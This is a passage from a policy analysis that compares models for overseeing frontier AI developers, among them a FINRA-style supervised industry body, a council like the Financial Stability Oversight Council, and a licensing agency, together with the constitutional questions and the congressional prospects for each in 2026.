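In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (Selig, 2026), the CFTC's chairman defended such bodies, arguing that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. Thomas, then a Harvard law student, argued similarly that AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and that their technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. He added that compulsory membership would ease the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that spent time on safety would no longer lose customers to a rival that skipped it. A law could also protect the members' joint safety rules from antitrust suits,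 much as SEC supervision protects the exchanges' rules.

The NASD's history shows how a supervised industry body can fail. In 1994 economists found that dealers on its NASDAQ market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle claims that they had colluded. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police them and required it to give the public more seats on its board.

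### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI similar to FINRA. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wanted developers to provide most of the money and the board to include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Independent members would hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

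The body would choose the benchmarks used to identify frontier models, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or had open weights.

Hassabis thought the body could go further in an emergency and coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". That is close to pacing, but he did not explain who would decide or how the body would check that work had slowed.

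Rivals received the proposal unusually well. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones.

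Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Under the plan, the industry would fund an independent regulator that answered to the SEC, and both technology and financial firms would help write its safety standards. But Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn wrote that it was unclear which tests the regulator would run or what the SEC would do.

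Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House accord that followed in September encouraged companies to develop standards together but did not put a supervisor over them. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of the year.

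### A detailed design

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, worked out many of the details that Hassabis had left open:

- **Membership.** Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used in training, would have to join. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because established firms could use it to their own advantage.
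- **Supervisor.** An agency built around CAISI's testing staff would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule by a set date and write its own if the members failed to produce an adequate one.
- **Board.** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent governor would need a majority of both groups.
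- **Enforcement.** Inspectors would audit developers from data selection to monitoring after release. Developers would have to test models before using them, even internally.
- **Money.** Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so that the body did not depend on a few developers.

The rule on internal models matters most for pacing because it covers research that a review before release would miss. Such a body could also make a common trigger for pausing binding on all its members, though it would still need a measure of progress that they accepted.

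Foreign developers would have to meet the same standards but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign closed model only after the body had certified it, and the supervisor would keep a register of approved open-weight models. Thomas accepts that a determined user could get around these controls, but he expects them to work better on businesses, which account for most use.

In April he proposed a board seat for each developer and a new supervising agency. By July he preferred elected industry seats, because with a seat for each firm the board would be too large and a single company could more easily push for rules that suited it. He also came to favor building on CAISI, which has the technical staff but has been unstable. According to Kahn, its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because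 he once worked for Anthropic.

### Would the companies control it?

Critics can point to FINRA's record. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, complained that its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it did not label any firm, though consultants whom Kahn cites thought at least 13 deserved it.

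An AI body might have only a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000 or more, and each would have great political influence. Thomas replies that officials and the public can watch a dozen firms more closely than thousands. He also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, since any rule costs some firms more than others. But rivals have little reason to expose conduct that benefits all of them, as the NASDAQ dealers showed. A supervisor that can write rules itself is therefore a better safeguard than competition among members.

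In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before 2008, when the firms that issued bonds paid for the ratings. They propose that neutral donors or government pay for writing the standards, that industry pay for shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of public service evaluate the models.

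Thomas's levy would reduce any one developer's control over the budget, but industry money would still fund the rule-writing. He would also borrow company engineers to help draft the rules. The disagreement is partly about where expertise can come from. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and neutral donors might struggle to pay for many.

Nguyen and colleagues raise two further problems that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. They want rules for classified findings in place before there are any. They also warn that the science of testing models is immature, so early results should be treated as provisional. They would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single test score,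 since the model may soon change.

### Would it stay private, and would it be constitutional?

Kevin Frazier doubts that a body like FINRA would stay fast and flexible. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the government gradually took control of self-regulation in finance. After 1934 the exchanges largely governed themselves, while the SEC kept the power to intervene, which its chairman William O. Douglas called a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

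Frazier thinks the Constitution would push an AI body the same way. Congress cannot let a private group shut firms out of a market without close government supervision, but that supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's wider challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

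The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. If the courts agreed, an AI body copied from FINRA would be unconstitutional too.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who wrote the Washington Examiner article, has a sensible answer to much of this, which is to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would run tests, investigate failures and recommend action, and a federal agency would make the final decision before any serious penalty took effect. Requiring the agency's decision would slow efforts to block a model, but routine updates to tests could still take effect quickly. Congress would have to vote again after five years to keep a compulsory scheme.

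Frazier would instead set up several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. This would use expertise that the government already has. But it would divide responsibility for dangers that span several fields, and the Brady inquiry identified such division as a weakness of financial regulation in 1987. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that developers lose control of a model.

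### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Finance already has a statutory council, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The council took over much of the Working Group's task of watching for risks that spread between markets. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the CFTC and five other federal agencies, plus an independent insurance expert.

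The law requires the council to meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress every year. It also created the Office of Financial Research, which supports the council and can subpoena data from financial firms. A levy on large banks funds the office.

The council can place a firm that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm could endanger the financial system. This step, called designation, requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the chair. The council can also recommend stricter rules to a member agency, which must adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

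The council's power to recommend rules helped break a deadlock over money market funds. In August 2012 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, abandoned a reform because most of her fellow commissioners opposed it. The council published its own proposals that November, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014. But the new rules were not sound, because they included the threshold for suspending withdrawals that may have sped up the run of March 2020.

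The council's designations did not last as long. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned MetLife's designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. GE Capital left the list that year after selling most of its business. Under Trump, the council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left the list empty, and in 2019 it made designation a last resort. The council dropped that policy in 2023 under Biden but did not designate any companies before he left office.

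A statute can therefore ensure that a council keeps meeting without ensuring that it uses its powers. Designation also requires evidence that satisfies a court, and an AI council would have to show that a particular developer was dangerous while experts still disagreed about how to measure the danger.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 exposed another limit. Congress had designed the council mainly to catch risks that no single agency covered, but this bank did not need designation because the Federal Reserve already supervised it. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully recognised the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it correct those they did find. In the podcast *Finishing the Progressive Financial Reform Agenda* (2024), the former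 Treasury official Graham Steele also discussed the loosening of bank rules that began in 2018.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a dangerous firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which has examiners and a rulebook. An AI council could not do the same with a developer until Congress created a comparable agency. A research office would be more useful to an AI council than the power to refer firms for supervision. If the office could subpoena records of developers' internal training runs, officials would learn things that developers now disclose only if they choose.

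Thomas opposes having a council of several agencies supervise AI because such councils have "proved cumbersome". The Brady report gave a similar warning in 1988. He adds that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president could now fire a CFTC chairman who defied the Treasury, as Brooksley Born did in 1998. Thomas sees this as a reason to rely on a private board whose members the president cannot dismiss, though the agency overseeing that board would still answer to the president.

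### An agency that can block a model

Amodei prefers a regulator with more direct power. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Altman has suggested an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

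Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe a possible licensing system in which approved auditors would check each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and a government body would then issue the licence. If officials did not object within a set time, the audit would count as approved, as in government reviews of company mergers. That would give developers the deadline that the voluntary review process of June 2026 lacks. Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to limit the use of export controls, since a licence would be worth little if the White House could still withdraw a model without explanation.

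| Weakness of a working group | Supervised industry body | Statutory council | Licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot bind firms | Binds every member | Can bind only firms it designates | Can refuse a licence |
| Can fall dormant | Has permanent staff and its own income | Must meet, but may leave its powers unused | Has continuing duties, but depends on its budget |
| Relies on what firms disclose | Can inspect members | Can demand data, if Congress allows it | Can require tests and audits |
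| Cannot protect joint rules from antitrust suits | Can, if the law provides for it | Cannot by itself | Firms that follow its rules need no agreement |
| May adopt the firms' view | Higher risk, because firms sit on the board | Lower risk, because only officials vote | Some risk, because it needs the firms' expertise |

A licensing agency is the clearest way to stop a dangerous release. But like Hassabis's standards body, it would not slow research inside a company unless it also licensed training or internal use. The agency would have to hire experts at government salaries, and Thomas doubts that Congress would raise the usual pay limits far enough.

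Whichever form Congress chose, somebody would have to enforce the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives two examples of enforcement from international finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and each country's own regulators enforce them, which also lets each country set its own pace. The committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III in 2017, but American regulators did not propose adopting them until 2023.

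### What Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. His administration has repeatedly opposed a licensing regime, so Amodei's agency is the least likely of these options before 2029.

The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it began with sponsors from both parties. Its requirements grow with the developer's size and include independent audits and risk-management plans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If it does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October,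 which include a federal role in testing models (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). She is well placed to chair the committee from January.

The hardest question may be whether a federal law should override state ones. A draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that states must stay free to go further than Congress and asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Beier and MacCarthy suggest a compromise in which federal law would replace state law only on biological weapons and cybersecurity.

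A supervised industry body could attract both sides, as Thomas hopes, because developers would help write the rules and the rules would be enforceable. The coalition would probably object to a board with company seats. It might accept one if the supervising agency could rewrite any standard, but Frazier's complaint about federal control would apply most strongly to that version.

### A working group as a first step

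A working group could start building an industry body before Congress acts. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to let developers set up an early version without antitrust risk. The developers would submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. A committee of officials could run this process. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the industry can supply most of the money and staff for a new body, but not "its own neutral convener".

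Preparing for a council or a licensing agency would take less negotiation. Officials could determine what information a regulator would need, test whether audits work and draft the legislation. The Super Intelligence Force could begin with its report due in February 2027.

The risk is that the temporary arrangement will satisfy those who might have demanded more, as the regulators' list of steps satisfied Congress in 1994. Congress provided for the NASD in 1938, but brokers did not have to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. Congress did not follow the Working Group with a statutory council until 22 years later, after a financial crisis. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali argues for preparing reforms of the technology industry before a crash.

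A president who wanted the committee to lead to something stronger could write that into its founding order. In his 1988 order, Reagan asked for views on legislation only "if appropriate". A new order could require a draft bill within a year and end the voluntary arrangement on a fixed date unless Congress had voted on a replacement.
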